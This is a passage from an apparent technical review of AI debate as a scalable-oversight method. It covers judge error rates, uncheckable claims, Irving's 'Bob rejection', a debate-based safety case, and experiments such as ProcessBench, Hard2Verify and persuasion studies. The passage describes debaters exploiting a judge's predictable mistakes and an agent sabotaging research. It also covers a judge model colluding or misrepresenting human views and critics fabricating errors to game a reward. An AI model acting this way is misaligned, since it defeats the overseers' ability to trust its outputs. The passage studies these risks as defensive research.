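In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the right answer to a problem *x* is whatever the instructions *M* produce when the oracle *O* answers their queries, written *M*ᴼ(*x*). Completeness and soundness mean that the debate finds this answer. If a developer hired less careful raters, *O* would change and so would the right answer, but the theorem would still hold.

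Let *W*(*z*) be the true answer to question *z*. A user wants *M*ᵂ(*x*), the result of following the instructions with true answers, rather than *M*ᴼ(*x*). The two results agree if *O* and *W* agree on every question that comes up in the computation, or if their disagreements don't affect the outcome.

Irving makes a similar distinction in a forum comment. Instead of letting the debaters choose one branch of an argument, one could follow every branch, which would take exponential work. Safety then depends on whether this full computation is safe, even when slightly altered, and on whether debate training produces something close to it. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe regardless of the protocol.

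### Three kinds of last claim

How much *O* and *W* can differ depends on the claim. Some last claims are matters of judgement by definition. For example, the plan for reviewing caffeine studies excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw, and a flaw is clear if competent readers find it clear. But whether a study has any flaw at all depends on what the researchers did, so raters who see nothing wrong in the write-up may be mistaken. Similarly, if "ambiguous" means that a court would find a clause ambiguous, raters can only predict what the court would decide.

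The judge can check other claims with some work. In the software example from prover-estimator debate, the last claim is about which version of a library the production system runs. The judge can look this up, and the answer is reliable as long as the debaters can't tamper with the system. The theorems count the judge's questions but not the work each one takes. If an analyst needs a day to check one study's statistics, checking 300 studies would take 300 days, but a debate needs only one of them checked. Debate is especially useful for claims like this, provided the judge does the check instead of going by what sounds plausible.

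The judge also cannot check some claims. Suppose the researchers behind one caffeine study have deleted their dataset, and the debate ends on the claim that the data showed a benefit. The oracle can answer only 0 or 1, so the rater has to guess.

Suppose the data showed no benefit, so *W*(*z*) = 0, but the rater finds a benefit more plausible, so *O*(*z*) = 1. In the written-transcript protocol, the correct entry is 1. If Alice truthfully writes 0, Bob points to that step, the rater answers 1, and she loses. If she writes 1, Bob can't win by attacking the entry, even if both debaters know what the data showed. The theorem's honest strategy is to report the judge's guess, so the theorem guarantees agreement with that guess, not with the truth. In the stochastic protocol, if 70 per cent of raters would guess yes, the correct figure is 0.7, which measures the raters' opinions rather than what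 the data showed.

| Last claim | Example | What the judge's answer is | What the winning side has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by judgement | Is this flaw clear? | The truth, by definition | The claim is true |
| Checkable at a cost | Which library version is in production? | The result of a check | The claim is true, if the judge did the check properly |
| Uncheckable | What did the deleted dataset show? | A guess | The judge would guess the same |

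The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea behind debate and related methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. A claim about a deleted dataset may be shorter than the original question, but people can't judge it reliably.

Alice can sometimes avoid an uncheckable claim by arguing from evidence that still exists, such as a summary table in the published article. The judge can check the table but still has to decide how much to trust it. Alternatively, the instructions could require raters to answer no to any claim that nobody can check. This stops unsupported falsehoods from winning, but true answers that depend on the deleted data also lose. The phrasing would also matter, since raters would answer no to both "the data showed a benefit" and "the data showed no benefit".

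### The answer depends only on the question

Unlike an oracle, a person may answer differently after reading a fluent speech by Alice. The written-transcript protocol keeps such speeches from the rater by showing only the entries that the disputed step depends on.

But Alice wrote those entries. In the caffeine example, she justifies her decision about each study by quoting from it, and she chooses which passages to quote. Formally, this breaks no assumption, because different selections of quotations are different strings of bits and therefore different questions to the oracle, each with its own right answer. If raters call a flaw clear after reading one passage and unclear after reading another, both verdicts are correct by definition. Alice can then persuade raters by choosing which question they answer. The instructions can limit this by fixing what each question must contain, such as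 the study's whole methods section, but the rater then has more to read.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out another problem with judging each claim separately: a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. Suppose "large study" means more than 100 participants in one claim and more than 10,000 in another. Each claim may be true under its own definition, so a judge who sees them one at a time accepts both, though together they don't support the conclusion. Even a judge who ruled on every claim might miss this. Cross-examination penalizes such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent check across claims. Buhl and colleagues hope later protocols can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

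### The debaters can predict the judge

Debaters can run a search or read a sensor themselves, but they have to predict a human rater's judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that assuming AI systems can do this very accurately on every question may credit them with too much power. They leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

Small errors in predicting the rater can hide a deliberate lie. Suppose Alice writes out an argument with 1,000 judgements, and each debater mispredicts the rater on 1 per cent of them, independently. Bob's predictions then differ from her entries in about 20 places. Alice is wrong about the rater in about ten of these, and Bob is wrong in the other ten. If he can't tell which errors are hers and picks a place at random, he wins about half the time. If Alice has also told one deliberate lie, there are about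 21 places and Bob wins about 52 per cent of the time, so lying hardly changes her chances.

Bob can do better if he knows how confident to be in each prediction and attacks where he is most confident. If the two debaters make the same mistakes, perhaps because they are copies of one model, they agree on the mistaken judgements, so Bob has no reason to attack them.

### The judge is right wherever the debate goes

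Completeness has to hold against every strategy Bob might use, and he may take the debate to any step, so the judge has to be right about unusual questions as well as typical ones. Training also encourages a debater to look for questions that the judge gets wrong, because it rewards every win on a misjudged claim. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do alignment research. It argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

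The following figures illustrate what such errors could cost. They don't come from any of the papers, and the error rate is invented. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, scattered at random, and always gives the same wrong answer to the same question. Alice has a true argument with 1,000 steps, each a different question for the judge, and she writes the truth at every step. Bob can predict where the judge is wrong. Alice is safe only if the judge is right about all 1,000 steps, which has probability

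0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. On average, Bob can choose among ten steps where the judge would wrongly rule against her. To give Alice a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the judge could be wrong on no more than about 1 question in 19,500.

If Bob couldn't predict the judge's errors, he would have to choose a step at random and would win only 1 per cent of the time. The danger therefore comes from his skill at predicting the judge, which the theorems require him to have.

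Alice could copy the judge's wrong answers into her transcript, which would protect each entry from attack. But if the argument needs all 1,000 steps to be true, a single wrong "no" makes the transcript end in "no". By the theorem's definition, the right answer to the original question is then "no", even though in reality it is "yes".

A dishonest Alice, by contrast, needs one false step that the judge will accept. Suppose any one of *n* false steps would be enough to reach her conclusion, and the judge accepts each with a probability of 1 per cent. If she can predict which steps the judge will accept, she succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, provided the judge accepts her true steps.

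| *n* | Chance that an honest argument of *n* steps has no exploitable step | Chance that at least one of *n* false steps gets past the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

Rewording can help both an honest and a dishonest Alice. Suppose the judge errs 1 per cent of the time, independently on each wording, and Alice can word every step in three ways. The chance that the judge rejects all three wordings of a given true step is one in a million, so an honest Alice can find acceptable wordings for all 1,000 steps 99.9 per cent of the time. A dishonest Alice with only one false step needs about 300 wordings of it for a 95 per cent chance of success. The honest Alice has this large advantage only because the judge's errors depend on the wording. If the judge is mistaken about the subject itself, rewording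 a true claim won't get it accepted, and a dishonest Alice may succeed with the first wording she tries.

### More raters and shared mistakes

If raters make independent mistakes, using more raters helps. If each has a 20 per cent chance of answering a question wrongly, the majority of 11 raters is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong less than once in a billion times.

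Suppose 60 per cent of the population believes that a very large study can't have a flawed design. When such a study does have one, a single rater gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time. The majority of 101 raters is right only about 2 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. Sampling more raters gives a more precise estimate of the share who would say yes, but doesn't change what people believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind.

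Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. This is reasonable when answers vary from one rater to the next, because no debater can anticipate the errors and the better argument still gets more reward on average. But in the 1,000-step illustration, only the location of the errors is random. Once Bob has learned where they are, he can exploit the same ones in every debate, so more training makes them more harmful.

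### Arguments that survive the judge's errors

If a few wrong answers can't change an argument's conclusion, *M*ᴼ(*x*) and *M*ᵂ(*x*) can agree even though the judge is sometimes wrong. How many wrong answers it takes to change the conclusion depends on which answers are wrong.

The five-level argument with 99 parts to each claim has 9.5 billion last claims. If 66 parts support every true claim and a majority is enough, at least 17 of the 66 supporting answers must be wrong to overturn a true claim one level up. When the judge is wrong about a random 1 per cent of the last claims, the chance of this happening to any particular claim is below 1 in 10¹⁵. Hardly any errors get past the lowest level, so the conclusion is safe.

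If the errors fall in the worst places, 17⁵ of them (about 1.4 million, or 0.015 per cent of the last claims) are enough to make the argument fail. The same argument survives random errors at a rate of 1 per cent, which is 67 times higher.

Even when the conclusion still holds, Alice has to predict the judge's errors to win. In the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, if Alice always tells the truth, she loses about 1 per cent of debates to random errors by the judge, so she almost certainly loses at least one of the 4,700 debates the verifier runs. If she instead gives the judge's answer wherever the judge is wrong, she never loses. Her answer to the original question is still true, but she has reached it by agreeing with the judge's mistakes.

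Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their 2023 paper with two open questions: whether debate can verify some class of computations when the oracle errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, and whether it can do so when the oracle makes arbitrary errors on a randomly chosen set. The 0.015 per cent and the 1 per cent show how much easier the random case can be. In either case, debate is unlikely to verify an argument that needs every step, because a verifier that has only the judge's answers can't distinguish a true step the judge wrongly rejects from a false step it rightly rejects.

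### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to handle some of the judge's systematic errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions but that nobody knows which ones. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Irving calls this "Bob rejection".

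If Alice's false argument relies on the judge's errors, Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. But he can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so an honest Alice needs an argument that withstands this. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on a fraction ε of questions. The judge's own errors add to Bob's changes, so an honest argument may in effect have to survive wrong answers to a fraction 2ε of questions.

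Suppose the only questions are about the 99 papers, all equally likely, and ε is 15 per cent. Bob can then change up to 14 answers. If the judge would say that 66 papers support the claim, at least 52 remain and Alice keeps her majority. If the judge would say that only 55 do, Bob can reduce the number to 41 and Alice loses.

In practice, the fraction has to refer to a much larger collection of questions. Irving considers two: the natural distribution, which is the questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which is the last claims that arise when well-trained debaters play. Trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny part of the natural distribution, and the judge might be wrong about most of these even if it errs on only 1 per cent of the natural distribution. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained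 debaters, but they still have to assume that the judge is mostly right on it.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, raises the opposite problem. If the collection contains a million questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can overrule the judge on 10,000 of them. He could change all 99 answers in a single debate, and then Alice couldn't win even if all of them had supported her. Wei Dai's own example is a debate about whether a particular computer program ever halts. The oracle answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so Bob could change them all. This assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question under debate, which Irving's more detailed protocol lets him do.

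Wei Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε when there are no known right answers to compare with the judge's. One suggestion in reply is to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions. This can reveal errors due to haste or ignorance, but not errors the experts share. The other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This gives the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

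The rule may be too large for Bob to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. To find out whether the rule marks a question, someone asks Cliff, who returns to his saved state after each answer and so can't adapt to earlier questions. To check that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions, the verifier asks him about a random sample, which takes no human time. However, Cliff must have worked out in advance how he would treat questions that might arise anywhere in the argument, which could be very hard. In addition, debaters with limited computing power can correct only errors that follow a pattern they can describe efficiently.

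### The judge in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it by producing false results. It makes four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
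2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training during use keeps its error rate below a limit ε.
4. With this error rate, it can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The judge matters most for claim 2. Nobody can compare all of the agent's answers with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with a hypothetical computation that produces every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge evaluate the end of every branch. Its results will be mostly true only if the human judgements have limited systematic error relative to reality and the simulation has limited systematic error relative to the humans.

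Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to support the claim about human judgement. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well in mathematics may do worse elsewhere. In fields without known answers, researchers could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether known biases affect them, but this wouldn't reveal biases that nobody has thought of. It is also unclear how low the systematic error would have to be.

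The main worry about the simulation is that a capable judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues would first try to show by testing that the model isn't capable of such deception. They don't know whether this argument would work for a judge model capable enough for the simulation. If it doesn't, they hope the methods that prevent the agent from scheming will also work for the judge model.

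The sketch also reduces what the judge has to do. It covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements, on which Buhl and colleagues expect people to be more biased. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. This would need a limit like Irving's ε, since a debater with an unlimited right to block would block every claim it was about to lose.

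Claim 4 allows for the judge's remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent uses every one in a coordinated plan to cause harm. They then argue that the agent can't take enough bad actions to succeed. The agent works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each run, for example every 12 hours. A separately trained checker then debates the resulting research paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

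Repeated checks help only if they can fail separately. If each of ten debates had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing a false paper, all ten would pass it once in ten billion times. But if the paper exploits a mistake that the judge makes every time, all ten will pass it. To succeed, the agent therefore has to find a falsehood that the judge reliably accepts, and training on the judge's verdicts could teach it to do that.

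Buhl and colleagues find it plausible that people make fewer errors where errors would be more serious, so the remaining ones do little harm. That may be true of ordinary mistakes, but an agent that wanted to cause harm would look for the serious errors that people still make. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case and say that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

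### When the judge is a trained model

Developers usually train a reward model to imitate human ratings and use it for most of the verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such a model is trained on a limited number of samples, so the oracle in practical debates is likely to be flawed. If *O*′ is the reward model, the theorems guarantee *M*ᴼ′(*x*), the result of following the instructions with the reward model as the oracle. This is the true answer only if neither the human raters' errors nor the reward model's errors in imitating them change the result.

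In some ways a reward model fits the theorems better than a person does. With fixed settings, it gives the same output for the same text, and it can't get tired or remember an earlier speech. The 20 million judgements in the stochastic protocol would be impractical to collect from people, but a developer might run a small model that many times. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the model's judgement but doesn't correct its mistakes.

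Debaters can also learn to predict a reward model more accurately than they can predict a human rater, because they receive its verdict in every training debate. This helps an honest Alice avoid losing by accident, but it also helps both debaters find the model's errors, which are likely to be most common on questions unlike those it was trained on. If people rated ordinary questions and the debaters then learned to raise unusual ones, the reward model would have to judge claims with few examples in its training data.

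To check a claim about a library version, a reward model needs access to the production system, just as a person would. Without that access, the judge can only guess at a claim that a person could have checked.

If Alice, Bob and the reward model all come from the same base model, they may share mistakes. Likewise, 101 copies of one reward model on a panel could easily all make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that shared weights, data and training make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. Its forum version adds that debate may not work for some tasks because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence.

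A developer can catch some of these errors by having people answer a random sample of the last claims and comparing their answers with the reward model's. Suppose the debaters have found a type of claim that the model misjudges. If that type makes up 20 per cent of last claims, a sample of 100 almost certainly includes some. If it makes up only 1 per cent, the sample includes at least one about 63 per cent of the time. The developer can then retrain the model on the claims where it differs from people. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that the model learned from people, because the people checking are likely to make them too.

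## How people and models do at the two tasks the proofs rely on

The proofs rely on Bob to find a false step in Alice's argument and on the judge to rule correctly on the step he points to. Researchers have measured both abilities, mostly outside debates and mostly in mathematics and programming, where they can establish the right answer independently.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) is a widely used test of the first ability. A model reads a mathematics problem and a step-by-step solution, and either identifies the earliest wrong step or marks the whole solution correct. Only the earliest error counts, because a later step may follow correctly from a false premise, and whether that step is wrong is debatable. In the written-transcript protocol, Bob's safest move is also to point to the first false step.

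*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of finding the first error in a solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were given 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. Twenty-nine models then looked for the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, had held the best score on *ProcessBench*, 78.3, but scored only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

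The table shows how four of the models did. Each figure is the average of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

| Model | Tells flawed solutions from correct ones | Names the first error, or rightly finds none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 49% |

A model that approves every solution scores 50 per cent in either column, and Llama-3.3-70B nearly did this in the second. Judging from its published scores, it accepted about 98 per cent of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 1 per cent of the flawed ones. The other three models could usually tell that a solution contained a mistake but were much worse at locating it. This is a mild form of the problem in the 2020 human debates, where the honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't find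 the flaw.

Bob's chances are better than these figures in one respect, because he wins by pointing to any false step, not only the first. They are worse in another, because the models that wrote the solutions were trying to solve the problems, whereas a dishonest Alice would look for mistakes that Bob is likely to miss.

The same data show that an honest Alice's job is hard. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. In the written-transcript protocol, one wrong step is enough for Bob to beat Alice.

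A newer model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as GPT-5 on a different set of proofs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *FaithSieve* that it gave the right answer for 253 of 350 olympiad problems (72 per cent) and 150 of 200 university-level ones (75 per cent). They then let it use the proof-checking language Lean, through a system that splits a proof into small inferences, picks out suspicious ones and translates them. This raised the accuracy to 81 per cent on the olympiad problems and 84.5 per cent on the university-level ones.

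The translation is the difficult part, because Lean checks only the statement it receives. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, Lean may prove *c* directly from *a* and leave an error in the step to *b* undetected. A translation can also drop an assumption or reverse an implication. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model compare each translation with the original, and they disregard Lean's result if the two differ in meaning. If debaters proved their mathematical claims in Lean, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, someone would still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what Alice said in words.

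*LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the first-error task to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and several kinds of logical reasoning. In all these tests, though, a step is wrong because of a fact or a rule of logic. In the contract example, a step is wrong if raters would reject it, so Bob has to predict their opinion, an ability that locating errors in proofs doesn't test.

### Training a critic, and criticising the critic

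Bob could become better at finding errors if training rewarded him for it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did something close to this. Experts scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model learned to critique each proof and predict its score. But the critic could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if it made up the errors in its critique.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors in a critique were real and justified the score. When they added its rating to the critic's reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model also produced those quality ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the critic learning to get higher ratings from it without writing better critiques.

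This second model does much the same job as the judge in a debate, who looks only at the error that Bob reports. Shao and colleagues concluded from labelling proofs that reviewing a reported error is easier than finding one. The written-transcript protocol depends on this, because the judge couldn't have found the false step alone.

They also used the critic to train a model that writes proofs. When this model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. This is a reason to have errors found by an opponent who gains from finding them.

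Running the critic many times made it more likely to find a real error. On the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the system ran out of attempts. Experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its proofs of those five had passed all 64 checks.

The proof-writer's reward depended on the critic's score, so training could reward flaws that the critic missed. Shao and colleagues responded by retraining the critic on new proofs that were hard to check. In the last two rounds they labelled these proofs automatically, and they report that the labels agreed well with expert opinion. This is encouraging for debate training, but the experiment covers only competition problems whose proofs the critic can read in full. It doesn't test arguments too long to write out, where obfuscation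 becomes a danger.

### Whether the judge checks what the critic claims

Finding an error is useful only if the judge acts on it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge saw the task and the solution but not the tests or the answer key. For comparison, Elasky and colleagues also ran the experiment without the critic, so the judge heard only the proposer.

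The judge's F1 score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Transcripts were also reviewed to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Change in F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
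| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Where the critic helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

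In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges in these pairings also did less checking when they had a critic's opinion to read, and tended to summarise it instead. Because both happened in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

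Removing every message after the critic's first made no measurable difference. This fits the written-transcript protocol, in which Bob speaks once and the verifier then checks the step he named.

The experiment bears on the assumption that the judge settles the disputed point correctly, but none of its critics were trying to deceive. The critics could agree with the proposer, and nobody trained them to win. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. A judge that does about as well as its critic might do badly with a dishonest critic.

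### Judges with nothing to look up

Debate has often improved the judge's accuracy when debaters can quote from a text and software confirms the quotations for the judge. The proofs also require the judge to be right when there is no text to consult.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included five sets of 128 questions without source text, on general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. The judge chose between two answers alone, after a debate, or after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the adviser, and each of four models served as judge.

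Judges were more accurate after a debate than after listening to the adviser. But the adviser is a weak comparison, since it misleads the judge in half the trials by design. Compared with answering alone, debate gave mixed results:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

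Kenton and colleagues consider the first two judges the most relevant, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. These judges benefited little or not at all. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people, too, have judged more accurately after debates than after hearing one adviser who is wrong half the time. Those experiments gave the judges quotations from a text, so they don't show how well people judge when there is no text to quote.

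Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used much harder questions in a more recent experiment, reported in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They had pairs of strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each strong model had to defend its original answer for five rounds.

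| How the judge decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two experts who don't respond to each other | 57.0% |
| After the experts try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

On average, these judges gained nothing from the arguments beyond learning which two answers to consider. One of the two experts' answers is always right, so tossing a coin between them would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the judges did no better. Judges with no help did much worse, but they had to choose among all the options.

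The results behind this average vary widely. GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer after 64 and 69 per cent of the debates on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Gemma-3-4B did so after 50 and 47 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also found that debate did slightly better than their own method when the judge was stronger.

In Jiang and colleagues' method, the experts look for the point where they disagree and may adopt each other's answer. They ended up agreeing at least 96 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer in all but 2 of 607 cases. The accuracy of 62.1 per cent therefore depends mainly on the experts and is weak evidence of the judge's ability. A judge who always sided with the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent. The method also assumes that the experts generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, which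 a supervisor can't be sure of.

In both experiments, the judge reads everything the debaters wrote and then answers the whole question. In the theorems, the dispute is first narrowed to one small claim, and the judge rules only on that claim. Poor results on whole questions show that arguing back and forth isn't enough to make a weak judge reliable, but they don't show that a judge would fail on the small claim.

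### When the wrong side is more persuasive

Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to argue for. On the questions without a source text, it chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time. A judge who heard only this model was about as likely to accept its answer when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Training on the judge's verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes.

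When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges noticed many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. The strongest judge's overall accuracy was about the same as with one adviser.

In all five settings that Kenton and colleagues compared, debaters won more often when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. On the questions without a source text, this advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters became stronger. The advantage may also come partly from training, since developers had already trained these models to be honest, which could make them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

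Jiang and colleagues took their hardest questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. On these, judges chose the right answer after only 33 to 44 per cent of debates, and would have done better by picking one of the two experts' answers at random. Either they found the wrong expert more convincing, or they sometimes chose an answer that neither expert had defended.

The most extensive recent evidence on human judges comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. On questions of British policy, the AI systems shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared in advance.

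People were persuaded mainly by the number of factual claims in a conversation. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues had each person talk to one persuader, with no opponent to point out false claims, so their results don't show that people would judge a debate badly. They do cast doubt on the assumption that a person's answer depends only on the question and not on who is arguing or how well. They also show that a judge can't be expected to recognise false claims without help.

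One of their findings favours protocols in which the judge reads very little. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Alice has even less room to overwhelm a judge with claims if the judge sees only one disputed step. But the experiment doesn't show that people recognise a false claim more easily when they see fewer claims.

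### A direct test of prover-estimator debate

None of the experiments above follows a protocol from the theorems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. They followed the 2025 version of the protocol.

The debates concerned multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alice and Bob both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, and Guan and Hou later repeated the training with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Bob learned from the difference between the probabilities he gave the subclaims and the judge's verdicts on them. Alice learned from her rewards in the debate and was updated once for every five updates to Bob. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge,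 and a majority vote over several of the judge's answers decided the last claim in each debate.

The training failed. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent without clearly improving. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, her subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave every subclaim a probability near 50 per cent even though he had the passage.

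Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a basic mismatch between the theorem's incentives and what models can learn through ordinary training, not merely to a lack of scale. Their results don't establish this. Alice hardly changed during training, so she can't have explored the strategies available to her. Guan and Hou also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations, and any of these could explain the failure. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for only 120 rounds of updates took four days.

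The proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, and training didn't find him in this experiment. The experiment also didn't test the protocol's main purpose, because Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation.

Li and colleagues' sampling protocol would avoid part of this difficulty, because a simple program can play Bob if the argument's rule is simple enough. Alice would still have to divide a claim into parts that support it, and the small models were bad at that.

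### How often the last ruling would be right

None of these studies reports how often a judge is right about the last claim of a debate. Guan and Hou say their rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness, but they give no error rate for the judge.

Data from Pandit and colleagues allow a rough estimate for mathematics. In one of their tests, models judged every step of a solution, and a solution counted as accepted only if the model accepted all its steps. GPT-5's published scores imply that it was right on 94 per cent of one kind of solution (flawed or correct) and 86 per cent of the other, but we can't tell from the scores which figure belongs to which kind.

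If GPT-5 judged written-transcript debates about these solutions, Bob could beat an honest Alice on either 6 or 14 per cent of the correct ones by pointing to a step that GPT-5 had rejected. He would have no winning move on either 14 or 6 per cent of the flawed ones, because GPT-5 had accepted every step.

These solutions have about nine steps each, and an argument of 1,000 steps is as long as about 108 of them. Even at the lower error rate of 6 per cent per solution, and if errors in each nine-step stretch were independent of the others, a correct argument of that length would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of containing no step the judge would wrongly reject.

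An important weakness of the estimate is that GPT-5 saw the whole solution, whereas the judge in a debate sees only the disputed step and what it depends on. Seeing less could make the ruling easier, because there is less to read, or harder, because the context is missing. Current models may also do better than GPT-5. But the estimate is for mathematical steps, which a judge can work through, and it doesn't indicate how often a judge would be right about a claim that nobody can check, such as what a deleted dataset showed.
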